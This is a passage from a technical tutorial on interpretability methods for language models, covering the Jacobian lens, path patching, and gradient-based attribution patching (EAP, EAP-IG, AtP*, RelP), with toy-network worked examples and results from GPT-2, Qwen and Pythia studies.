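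The average can differ from the effect in any particular text. In the toy network, the output's slope with respect to $x$ is 0.5 when $x = 0$ and 3.5 when $x = 1$, so its average over the two runs is 2. The logit lens gives 0.5 in both runs.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two lenses agreed closely in the last several layers, but the Jacobian lens also gave readable results in earlier ones. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. The Jacobian lens showed words such as "arithmetic" in early layers, then "nine", and then "seven". The tuned lens, which trains a map from each layer to match the model's final predictions, tended to skip such intermediate steps and show the output instead.

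To test whether the model used these representations, they also asked it to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped the stream's coordinates along the lens vectors for its choice and another item. The other item then appeared among the five most likely outputs in 88% of trials.

We would expect some success because the lens vectors come from effects on output tokens. A more informative test used concept vectors obtained by averaging activations. Gurnee and colleagues split each concept vector into two parts, a combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. They rescaled the two parts to the same size and repeated the swap with each. The swap succeeded in 59 per cent of trials with the lens part and 5 per cent with the remainder.

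The lens has only one vector per token, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Its results are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the lens fails there or those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words. Much of its advantage over the logit lens comes from including later positions, since a version restricted to the current position did only slightly better.

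An independent attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens on GPT-2 failed. It compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer the two were practically tied, with ranks of 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which should have been its strength. Fitting it to 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the typical rank it gave the token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens still did far better.

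This result is good evidence that the Jacobian lens is not always better, but it does not refute the findings on Claude. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the replication used far fewer texts to fit the Jacobian. Ranking the next token also does not test whether a lens can reveal intermediate steps that the model never outputs. A lens can also score well on this test by favouring common tokens, although correcting for token frequency did not change which lens scored better.

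Even where the lens works, it cannot identify which components read a direction, because $J_\ell$ combines all later layers into a single matrix. To find such components, Gurnee and colleagues used the weights to select the 1 per cent of heads in the middle layers whose OV circuits copied lens vectors most strongly and faithfully. Disabling these heads reduced the rate at which the model reported a concept injected into its activations. The rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent, while disabling random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. The reports therefore depend on the selected heads as a group, but the experiment does not show whether each head reads the injected vector itself or a copy that an earlier head made.

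*DV-Lens* (2026) applies an averaged Jacobian to individual columns of a model's weight matrices and lists the tokens that each column promotes. This identifies where an effect starts but doesn't separate the components that respond to it afterwards.

### Query Lens and the separate paths

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, wrote out the Jacobian in a way that makes the paths visible. Suppose a feature writes a vector $v$ at layer $\ell$. Let $J_A^k$ and $J_M^k$ be the Jacobians of the attention layer and MLP in layer $k$. Leaving out normalisation, the feature's effect on the logits per unit of activation is

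$$W_U\left[\prod_{k=\ell+1}^{L}(I + J_M^k)(I + J_A^k)\right]v$$

where later layers stand to the left. The identity matrix $I$ in each factor represents the part of the stream that passes the module unchanged. With only two later modules, the product expands to

$$(I + J_2)(I + J_1)\,v = v + J_1 v + J_2 v + J_2 J_1 v$$

The first term is the direct effect, which is all that the logit lens measures. Module 1 reads $v$ in the second term, and module 2 reads it in the third. In the last term, module 2 reads only the output that module 1 computes from $v$. The expansion therefore separates direct from indirect reading, but Query Lens adds the terms before ranking the tokens. Even four remaining layers would give 256 terms.

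To evaluate the rankings, Lee and colleagues raised a feature's activation in 100 neutral sentence openings and recorded which 25 tokens rose most in the predictions. They counted how many of these were in each lens's top 25. Query Lens matched more tokens than the logit lens in all four models in the main comparison, with 15.2 against 12.6 per cent in GPT-2 small and 9.4 against 8.3 per cent in Qwen-3-1.7B. Even the best of these scores is fewer than four matching tokens out of 25.

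They also tested a first-order version, which keeps $v$ and the terms with a single module and drops the rest. The results for Gemma-3-1B, which has 26 layers, show that including more paths does not always help:

| Layer of the feature | Logit lens | First-order version | All paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% |

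The logit lens finds almost nothing far from the output, because indirect effects matter so much there, but it does best close to the output. Lee and colleagues attribute its advantage there to noise, because the products of many Jacobians vary greatly between texts. Averaging may therefore hide the effects of paths through several modules, so the good results of the first-order version do not show that these paths are unimportant.

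In the first-order version, $J^k v$ is the change in module $k$'s output when $v$ is added to its input and nothing else changes, so it measures direct reading as a slope. Lee and colleagues calculated these responses for 1,000 features at each source layer of GPT-2 small, but they used them to study whether each layer reads through its own small subspace, not to list the readers of a particular feature. They fitted a map of rank 64 from the features at each layer to the responses at each later one, and found that maps to the same later layer had more similar column spaces. But a map's column space contains the responses it produces, so this result is more about where a layer writes than what it reads. The responses are also measured for whole layers, so a large response from an attention layer in GPT-2 small doesn't show which of its 12 heads are responsible.

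## Path patching: sending the change to one component at a time

A change to the residual stream normally reaches every later component. Path patching sends it to the input of one chosen component and leaves all other inputs unchanged. *Interpretability in the Wild* introduced the method to trace connections between attention heads, so the change it sent was a head's whole output. To find which components read a feature direction $d$, we send only $\delta d$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the source and base coordinates along $d$ at the layer and position of the swap.

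### The algorithm for a direction

The first step is to run the model on both prompts. From the base run, we save the residual stream, every component's output and the logit difference. From the source run, we need only the coordinate along $d$. We then pick a later component $c$, the receiver, which computes $f_c(h)$ from the stream $h$ in the base run. Because the stream is a sum, freezing everything between the swap and the receiver means that the receiver gets exactly $h + \delta d$. We can therefore add $\delta d$ to the saved input and recompute that one component:

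$$\Delta_c = f_c(h + \delta d) - f_c(h)$$

This tests whether the receiver reads the feature. To test whether the model uses what the receiver read, we run the base prompt again with the receiver's new output in place of the old one, let every later component recompute its output, and record the change in the logit difference.

```
base   = run(base_prompt)       # save streams, outputs, logit difference
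source = run(source_prompt)     # save the stream at layer s, position p
delta  = dot(d, source.h[s,p] - base.h[s,p])

for c in components after layer s:
    x    = copy(base.input[c])  # the stream at every position
    x[p] = x[p] + delta * d     # everything in between stays frozen
    new  = c(x)
    reading[c] = norm(new - base.output[c])

    patched = run(base_prompt, set output of c to new)
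    use[c]  = patched.logit_diff - base.logit_diff
```

The unembedding needs no second run, because its output is the logits.

One more run, with an ordinary swap that reaches every component, gives each component's total response. If a head's output changes in that run but $\Delta_c$ is zero, the head responded only to something that an earlier component wrote after reading the direction. If $\Delta_c$ equals the total change, direct reading is enough to explain the response. As in the toy network, a threshold can still hide a direct reader in one of the two runs, so the test is worth repeating with the runs exchanged.

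$\Delta_c$ is a vector, and its length is a convenient summary. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which studies an attention-based classifier of particle jets, uses this length to measure the effect of one head on another. One first-layer head changed the outputs of its four receivers by 1.19 to 1.45, while a second head changed the outputs of the same receivers by 0.85 to 0.90. These lengths are comparable because the receivers are the same. When comparing different receivers, it is better to divide by the length of each receiver's normal output, because a receiver that always writes long vectors will tend to have a large $\Delta_c$.

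Every path from the direction to the output has exactly one first reader, so running the tests of use on all the receivers and the unembedding covers each path once. If the effects do not add up to the effect of the ordinary swap, some of the paths interact, as they do in the toy network.

### Counting the forward passes

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a swap after the fourth layer leaves 96 heads and 8 MLP layers to test. Testing whether they read the direction takes about as much computation as one forward pass, because each component runs once on its altered input. The test of use needs a separate pass for every receiver. Testing each head's query, key and value inputs separately therefore takes 3 × 96 + 8 = 296 passes. With the base run, the source run, the ordinary swap and the test of reading, the total is about 300 passes for each pair of prompts, or 30,000 for 100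 pairs. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 heads per layer, a swap that leaves 24 of the 32 layers to run brings the total to about 2,332 passes per pair.

The test of reading can reduce this number, because a receiver whose output does not change cannot affect the logits and so does not need the second test. The reduction matters most for individual MLP neurons, since the eight remaining layers of GPT-2 small contain 24,576 of them.

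Tracing a whole circuit takes much more compute, because every head can be a sender as well as a receiver. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, with three inputs to test for each pair. Researchers usually work backwards instead. They find the heads that affect the logits directly, make those the new receivers, and repeat.

Even this is slow in larger models, so *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) first discards heads with a quick pruning method. One of its two pruning scores multiplies the size of a head's weights by the difference between its activations on the two prompts. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, pruning first cut the computation for path patching by 60 to 93 per cent. But the shorter search found, on average, only 52 to 78 per cent of the heads that the full search found, depending on the task. For a single direction,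 the test of reading is a safer filter, because discarding a component with a $\Delta_c$ of exactly zero loses no effect.

### Query, key or value, and at which position

The three inputs of a head can carry different information even in the same task. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) patched these inputs separately in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with 1,152 attention heads in its language part. Each image showed a row of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and the model had to answer a question such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The source run used a different image and a question about a different shape.

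When Gandikota and colleagues gave eight heads the queries from the source run, the model looked for the source's shape in the base image in 81.0 per cent of cases. When they gave eight heads the source image's keys instead, the model looked for the shape in the original question but used the source's layout in 83.1 per cent of cases. Most of these heads belonged to a group of 16 that match the question to the image. Giving that group the source image's values left the answer unchanged in 95.4 per cent of cases. Gandikota and colleagues say the values carry the panel's location, which was the same in both images, so this result does not show that the heads ignore their values.

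These patches copied whole queries and keys, which reflect everything earlier components did. To test whether a head reads a direction directly, we instead compute the query from $h + \delta d$ and keep the key and value from the base run. We then do the same for the key and the value, changing one at a time.

The position matters because a query affects the head's output only at its own position, whereas a key or value can affect the output at any later position that attends to it. Queries at the final token therefore cannot read a direction at an earlier word. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the matched location first appears at the word for the shape, and 16 other heads carry it to the colon before the answer. Patching the values that these heads read from all earlier tokens changed the answer as expected in 87.5 per cent of cases. Patching only the values at the shape word did so in 47.3 per cent, and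 patching only those at the question mark did so in 9.9 per cent. Testing one position at a time can therefore miss much of what a head reads.

Gandikota and colleagues also tested this connection in both directions. They patched the first group of heads at the shape word and let only the second group read the resulting values there, which changed the answer in 89.0 per cent of cases. When they kept the patch but gave the second group the original values, the original answer returned in 99.8 per cent of cases. This is strong evidence that the information passes through the second group at the colon. However, the second group may not read the first group's output directly, because other components at the shape word could respond to the patch first.

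Most open-weight models use grouped-query attention, as *PeekKV* (2026) notes, so a change to a shared key reaches several receiving heads. In Qwen3-VL-8B, four heads share each key, so Gandikota and colleagues isolated a single reader by changing the key for one head and leaving it unchanged for the other three. Changing the key for the whole group is closer to what happens when the direction changes in a normal run. It also captures effects that appear only when several heads in the group receive the change.

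### What to freeze

*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) froze every component outside the tested path, whereas *Interpretability in the Wild* recomputed the MLP layers. The stricter rule is necessary for a feature direction because if an MLP between the swap and the receiver is recomputed, the receiver gets both $\delta d$ and the MLP's response to it, and the test can't separate direct from indirect reading.

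Whether to freeze the components after the receiver is a separate choice. Letting them respond measures all the downstream effects of what the receiver reads, while freezing them measures only what the receiver writes directly to the logits. In the toy network, A's effect is 1 if B can respond and 0 if B is frozen. Comparing the two measurements is useful in a case Heimersheim and Nanda describe, where component A may affect the output only through B, or may affect it directly while B reads A and strengthens or weakens the effect. Ordinary patching gives the same pattern for both, but only the second has a direct path from A to the output.

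We can check the effect of normalisation by computing $\Delta_c$ twice, once with the scale recomputed from $h + \delta d$ and once with the scale from the base run. If a component responds only when the scale is recomputed, it responds because the swap changed the length of the residual stream vector.

### The indirect object identification circuit

In the original study's task, a text introduces Mary and John, John gives something away, and GPT-2 small should name Mary as the recipient. The prompts came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3 per cent of cases, and the logit difference averaged 3.56. The source prompts used three unrelated names.

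Each test took four forward passes. The first two recorded the activations on the base and source prompts. In the third, the researchers gave one sender head its output from the source prompt, froze the other heads, and recorded the receivers' resulting inputs. In the fourth, they ran the base prompt with only those inputs changed and measured the logit difference. They averaged the results over more than 200 pairs of prompts and worked backwards from the logits. The table below lists the results, with each head written as its layer and head number.

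| Receiver | Position | Senders found | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | Final token | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the name they attend to (name movers) |
| Logits | Final token | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Queries of the name movers | Final token | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" (S-inhibition heads) |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | Second "John" | Two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads | Signal that "John" has appeared before |
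| Keys of the induction heads | Token after the first "John" | 2.2, 4.11 | Record which token came before |

In the second step, the researchers investigated why the name movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. They sent each earlier head's source output only to the name movers' queries. Only four heads caused a large drop in the logit difference. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. The researchers called them S-inhibition heads because they reduce attention to the repeated name, which is the subject (S) of the second clause.

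They relied on two reasonable arguments instead of running the same test on the name movers' keys and values. The value matrices appeared simply to copy names, and "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key was unlikely to contain much about the task.

Path patching a head's whole output shows that two components are connected, but not which feature the connection carries. To find the feature, the researchers replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from altered prompts. Reversing the information about which name was repeated lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while reversing the information about where that name first appeared lowered it to −0.99, meaning the wrong name had the higher logit. The name movers therefore rely mostly on position. Patching only a direction that encodes this position signal into each name mover's query would test the connection more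 precisely.

The complete circuit has 26 heads, including some backup heads that matter only when others fail. When the researchers replaced the activations of all the other attention heads with averages from the three-name prompts, the logit difference was still 87 per cent of its normal value. The circuit does not cover the MLP layers. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them stopped the model from doing the task. The method allowed MLPs to respond to the patched change, so some of the connections in the table may pass through them.

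### Testing a claim with a tree of paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned path patching into a test for claims about any set of paths. They expand the formula for the whole network until every path has its own copy of the input. For the toy network, this gives

$$y = 0.5\,x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + 2x_3 - 1)$$

where $x_1$ goes straight to the output, $x_2$ goes through B, and $x_3$ goes through A and then B. With all three copies equal, the formula is the original network. To test the claim that B does not read $x$ directly, we leave $x_1$ and $x_3$ alone and change $x_2$. If the claim is right, the output should stay the same.

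Their score compares the error from changing the supposedly unimportant paths with the effect of changing all of them:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lvert y_{\text{base}} - y_{\text{patched}} \rvert}{\mathbb{E}\,\lvert y_{\text{base}} - y_{\text{source}} \rvert}$$

If the base run has $x = 1$, setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the output from 2.5 to 1.5, so the false claim explains 60 per cent. If the base run has $x = 0$, setting $x_2$ to 1 changes nothing, so the claim explains 100 per cent. The average over both pairs is 80 per cent, which shows that a claim can score high even when it leaves out a component that reads the feature.

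Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the test to induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", such a head attends to the token after the earlier "N" and copies it. In the standard explanation, the head's query comes directly from the current token, its value comes directly from the token being copied, and its key comes from an earlier head that records the token before the one being copied.

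They tested this in a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLPs, measuring the change in loss on each token of ordinary web text. The standard explanation scored only 28.2 per cent, on a scale where zero is the score for claiming that the two induction heads do not matter.

The results for the individual inputs explain why. With only the direct path from the current token to the query, the score was 48.7 per cent. Adding paths from the same token through the first-layer heads raised it to 72.6 per cent. For the value, the same addition raised the score from 64.1 to 86.2 per cent. The induction heads therefore read the token partly from the embedding and partly from what first-layer heads had written about it. Patching only the token would not have separated these two sources.

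With these extra paths, the combined explanation reached 48.6 per cent. Letting the query and key use the last three tokens raised it to 55.2 per cent. Examining the tokens where the explanation failed showed that one of the two heads also copied earlier words that tend to recur, whether or not a pattern was repeating. Including the paths for this second behaviour raised the score to 73.5 per cent.

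A high score means that the listed paths are enough to explain the behaviour, but the list may still be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical components that decide an answer by majority vote. If there are five, a list of three explains 100 per cent of the behaviour but omits the other two, which read the input in the same way.

### Readers that the test can miss

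For a fixed direction, pair of runs and set of frozen components, the test of whether a component reads the direction involves no approximation. If a later head responds to a copy of the direction instead of the original, its $\Delta_c$ will be zero, a distinction that weight screening could not make. But the result holds only for the change we chose. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 42-", where a number normally follows. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 reduced the probability of a number from 88.1 to 82.5 per cent, but giving the head a different number left the probability at 88.0 per cent. They suspect that the head helps detect whether the token is a number, which a swap between two numbers would not reveal.

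Restoring one path at a time can also miss components that matter only together. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron raises the logit of "Prize" only when it receives both words. If the input is two random words instead, restoring only the path from "Nobel" to the head or only the path from "Peace" to the neuron has no effect, but restoring both brings back "Prize". This is the AND gate described earlier, so breaking one path at a time would find both.

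One remedy is to test groups of readers in two ways, by passing on only their changes and by holding them fixed. *The Key Handoff* (2026) did this with eight selected heads in Nemotron-H, a model in which only some layers use attention. The first test nearly reproduced the effect under study, and the second sharply reduced it. However, a group's effect can't always be predicted from the effects of its members. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference on the name task by 3.68, less than removing only the 26 heads of the circuit.

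Another remedy is to average a path's effect over every combination of the other paths being open or closed. In the toy network, this gives 0.5 for the direct path, 0.5 for the path through B and 1.5 for the path through A and B, which add up to the total of 2.5. The averages give B's direct reading some credit whichever run we start from. With $k$ paths, there are $2^{k-1}$ combinations to test for each path, so *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) approximates the average with gradients.

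Their results also show that a small effect on the output may hide large effects that cancel. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they divided each first-layer neuron's contribution among its 128 connections to the next layer, then among its 16,384 paths to the output. For each division, they compared the sum of the parts' absolute values with their net sum. A higher ratio means more cancellation, and the ratio was about three times as high for paths as for connections. A component can therefore read a direction and pass it on strongly along several paths, yet have almost no effect in the test of use.

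### Isolating whole paths

The test of use isolates the first edge of a path but leaves everything after the receiver open. To follow the direction further, one has to isolate each later edge as well. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE* (short for Isolating Path Effects), do this for complete paths from the input to the logits. They carry only the change from one component to the next. For a path from the direction through components $b$ and $c$, the changes are

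$$\Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \delta d) - f_b(x_b)$$

$$\Delta_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta_b) - f_c(x_c)$$

where $x_b$ and $x_c$ are the components' inputs in the base run. Adding $\Delta_c$ to the final stream gives the effect of this path alone. Component $c$ never receives $\delta d$ itself, and no other component receives $\Delta_b$. Ordinary edge patching would let the change in $c$'s output reach every later component, so its score would combine all paths that share the edge.

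*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) uses a related operation on whole layers. The first layer on a path receives the original embedding of an entity, and each later layer on the path receives the output of the previous one. The layers in between keep their activations from a different prompt. This tests whether a single chain of layers is enough to retrieve a fact.

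There are too many paths to test them all. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP or around it, which gives 26 choices. With eight layers left, there are about 209 billion paths, without counting positions or separate queries, keys and values. Brunello and colleagues therefore start at the logits and extend a path backwards only while its effect exceeds a threshold. They assume that a complete path has no more effect than the shorter one it extends. The assumption fails if two extensions have effects of 1 and −0.95, because their combined effect is only 0.05. Liu and colleagues avoid this by calculating an upper limit for all possible extensions, but they tested their search on networks much smaller than a language model.

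On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, Brunello and colleagues' method recovered 97.5 per cent of the components in the known circuit and 47.6 per cent of its edges. On a public benchmark for circuits, it scored 2.24 for GPT-2, close to the 2.30 of edge patching and far above the 0.25 of a random circuit. For Qwen2.5 on the same task, it scored only 0.35, compared with 1.21 for edge patching and 0.28 for a random circuit. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few edges in the deeper model. The benchmark accepts only scores for edges, so they had to sum the scores of all paths through each edge. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the method separates paths that share an edge.

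## Attribution patching: estimating many edges with gradients

Path patching needs a separate forward pass for each component to test whether the output depends on what that component reads. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from a single backward pass, which computes the gradient of the output with respect to every activation. The estimate treats the model as linear around one run, so it can be badly wrong where the model is strongly nonlinear. Nanda proposed the method in *Attribution Patching* as a way to find candidates for researchers to test with exact patching.

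### The estimate for a component

Let $z$ be a component's output in the base run, $z'$ the output we want to patch in, and $y$ the logit difference. If $y$ were a linear function of $z$, the patch would change it by exactly

$$(z' - z)\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

with the gradient taken in the base run. Attribution patching uses this product as an estimate even though $y$ is not linear. The backward pass works back from $y$ through every later component, so the gradient includes the direct path to the logits and all the paths through other components. The product therefore estimates the total effect of replacing the component's output.

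One forward pass on each prompt gives $z$ and $z'$ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes about as much as four. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimates that attribution patching reduces the compute 30,000-fold.

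### The estimate for an edge

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same idea to edges and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). The input $x_v$ of a receiver $v$ is a sum of everything that earlier components wrote. Patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes that sum by $z'_u - z_u$ and leaves the inputs of all other components alone, so the estimate is

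$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_v}$$

The gradient is the same for every sender, so one backward pass is enough for all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small. It has to be taken with respect to $v$'s own input, as if each component had a separate copy of the stream. The gradient with respect to the stream itself would also include effects through every other component that reads it.

For an edge that starts at a feature direction, the change in the receiver's input is $\delta d$. The score of receiver $c$ is then

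$$s_c = \delta\, d\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_c} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_c}\cdot(\delta J_c d)$$

where $J_c$ is the component's Jacobian. The vector $\delta J_c d$ is a first-order estimate of $\Delta_c$, the change in output that path patching computes exactly. If a component responds only to what earlier components made of the direction, $J_c d$ is zero and so is the score.

The edge form therefore isolates direct reading, but its factor $\partial y/\partial z_c$ combines all paths from $c$ to the logits, so a high score does not show whether $c$ affects the logits directly or through a later head. The scores of all receivers, including the unembedding, add up to $\delta\, d\cdot\partial y/\partial h$, which is the node form applied to the direction at the point of the swap.

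Syed and colleagues warn against one popular measure of the output, the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the patch. It has its minimum, zero, in the unpatched run, so its gradient there is zero and every score would be zero too. The logit difference does not have this problem.

### Gradients in the toy network

In the toy network, $y = 0.5x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x + a - 1)$ with $a = 2x$. The slope of $y$ is 0.5 at $x = 0$ and 3.5 at $x = 1$, but moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises $y$ by 2.5. The table compares each edge's exact effect with its estimate. For effects measured from $x = 1$, it lists the size of the fall in $y$ when $x$ returns to 0.

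| Edge | Exact, from $x=0$ | Gradient at $x=0$ | Exact, from $x=1$ | Gradient at $x=1$ | Gradient averaged from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ → output | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x$ → B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| $x$ → A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The gradient at $x = 0$ misses head A completely. A reads the direction and writes 2, which is enough to activate B, but an infinitesimal change in A's output is too small to do so. At $x = 1$, the estimate for each edge is exact, so the sum of the estimates counts the interaction at B twice, as patching out does.

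Averaging the gradient over the whole move from 0 to 1 gives the true total. The slope is 0.5 until B becomes active at $x = 1/3$ and 3.5 after that, so the average is 2.5. This works for any smooth or piecewise linear function, because adding up the slopes along a route gives the total change. However, the averaged scores for single edges are not the effects of any single patch. B's score of 0.67 lies between its exact effects of 0 and 1. The scores divide the total in the same way as Kawakami and Tian's method.

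### Averaging gradients along a route

This averaging is the method of integrated gradients, which ACC++ also uses. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined it with edge attribution patching to make EAP-IG. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in $m$ steps, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients at each receiver's input:

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_v}\right|_{e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')}$$

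Here $e$ and $e'$ are the embeddings of the base and source prompts. The paper used five steps, which makes the method about five times slower than EAP. Five steps sample a sharp threshold only coarsely. In the toy network with $x = 1$ as the base run, for example, the gradients at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 average 2.9 instead of 2.5.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the edges' exact effects, and EAP scores always had a lower correlation. But EAP-IG did not consistently make the errors smaller, and it ranked the full set of edges less accurately than EAP. Its advantage was among the 50 or so most important edges. In subject-verb agreement, for example, EAP underrated the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, without which the rest of the circuit does not work.

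Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging only the gradients from the two original prompts. This did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement. In the toy network, this average gives 2, which is closer to the true value than either gradient alone.

Blending embeddings is less suitable for a feature direction because it changes everything that differs between the prompts. We can instead move only the coordinate along $d$ from its base value to its source value in $m$ steps, let the later components respond, and average the gradient at each receiver's input. The scores then add up to the effect of the ordinary swap, apart from the error from using a finite number of steps. To estimate the effect of a single edge, we would have to move the coordinate in one receiver's input at a time, which takes $m$ runs per receiver, while exact patching takes one.

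### How large the errors are

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with exact patching on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they interpret as attribution patching overestimating effects by about a factor of two.

To find out why, they moved the activation on an edge gradually from its clean to its corrupted value and recorded the output. For the edges with the largest errors, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overestimated the full effect. All of these edges started at the embeddings. A blend of two embeddings is an unusual input, which may explain the curve.

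Despite these errors, EAP recovered known circuits better on two of three tasks than ACDC, an automatic search that patches edges exactly. Recovering a circuit requires only that its edges score higher than the others, which can hold even when a score is wrong by a factor of two. In the indirect object task, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores above 0.25 in absolute value. Running ACDC on the edges EAP kept gave better results than EAP alone.

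The size of the change also affects accuracy. Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and poor for a whole residual stream vector. Replacing the whole vector can change its direction greatly while leaving its length about the same, and the gradient of the normalisation step approximates the effect of such a large change poorly. Swapping only the coordinate along a feature direction usually changes the stream much less, so the approximation should be relatively accurate at the point of the swap, though the components that read the feature can still respond nonlinearly.

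### Saturated attention

A screening method should above all avoid missing important components, because exact patching will later expose any that it wrongly included. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) looked for such misses in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and found two common causes.

Attribution patching can underestimate an effect when attention is saturated. Suppose a head scores one of two tokens 6 higher than the other. The softmax gives that token a weight of 0.998, and the slope of the weight with respect to the score is 0.0025. If a new query lowers the score by 8, the weight falls by 0.88, to 0.12. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.02, about 45 times too small. This is why many of the components that attribution patching missed were queries and keys.

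The repair is to compute the new attention weights $A'_{ts}$ exactly and use the gradient only from there on:

$$\sum_s (A'_{ts} - A_{ts})\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ts}}$$

For a query, recomputing the attention weights means combining the new query with the old keys and applying the softmax. A new key changes only one score for each query and leaves the other weights in the same proportions to each other, so a fast formula can update the weights. Correcting the estimates for every query and key in the model takes less computation than two forward passes.

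For a feature direction, the same repair works for every kind of component. Path patching already gives the exact $\Delta_c$ cheaply, so we can use it in place of $\delta J_c d$:

$$\tilde{s}_c = \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_c}\cdot\Delta_c$$

This removes any error that arises inside the reader. It also shows whether a score is low because the component does not respond to the direction or because the output is not sensitive to what the component writes. It does not remove errors that arise later. In the toy network with $x = 0$, head A's $\Delta$ is 2, but its score is still zero because B is inactive.

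### Effects that cancel

The other cause of misses is cancellation between direct and indirect effects, which lets a small error in estimating one of them hide the total effect. Suppose patching a component has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of −0.9, so the total is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11 per cent, the estimated total is almost zero.

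Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer. Each time, it sets the gradient through that layer's output to zero, which removes every path through the layer. It then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by one less than the number of layers. In the example, suppose the model has 12 layers and one of them carries the whole indirect effect. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 1, and dropping any other gives 0, so the result is 1/11, or about 0.09.

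In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the most important neurons that the plain method had missed. Of the three that stood out, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect paths. The method that combines both repairs is called AtP\*.

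GradDrop is most useful for a single pair of prompts. Cancellation tends to depend on the exact prompt, so averaging the absolute scores over many pairs reveals most of the affected components without GradDrop. The repair for queries and keys is still worthwhile even with averaging.

However, dropping a layer does not separate direct from indirect reading. If we apply GradDrop to the direction itself, the estimate loses all paths through the layer, including those where the layer reads only what an earlier component wrote. The edge scores distinguish the two, but they can have the same cancellation problem when a later component offsets what the reading component wrote.

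### Replacing the gradient

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the structure of attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining a network's output. The calculation still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. The difference is that the backward pass treats certain parts of the model as constants:

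| Part of the model | What the backward pass does |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Holds the denominator constant |
| GELU or SiLU activation, $x\,g(x)$ | Holds the factor $g(x)$ constant |
| Product of two inputs in a gated MLP | Halves the gradient |
| Linear layer | Uses the ordinary gradient |

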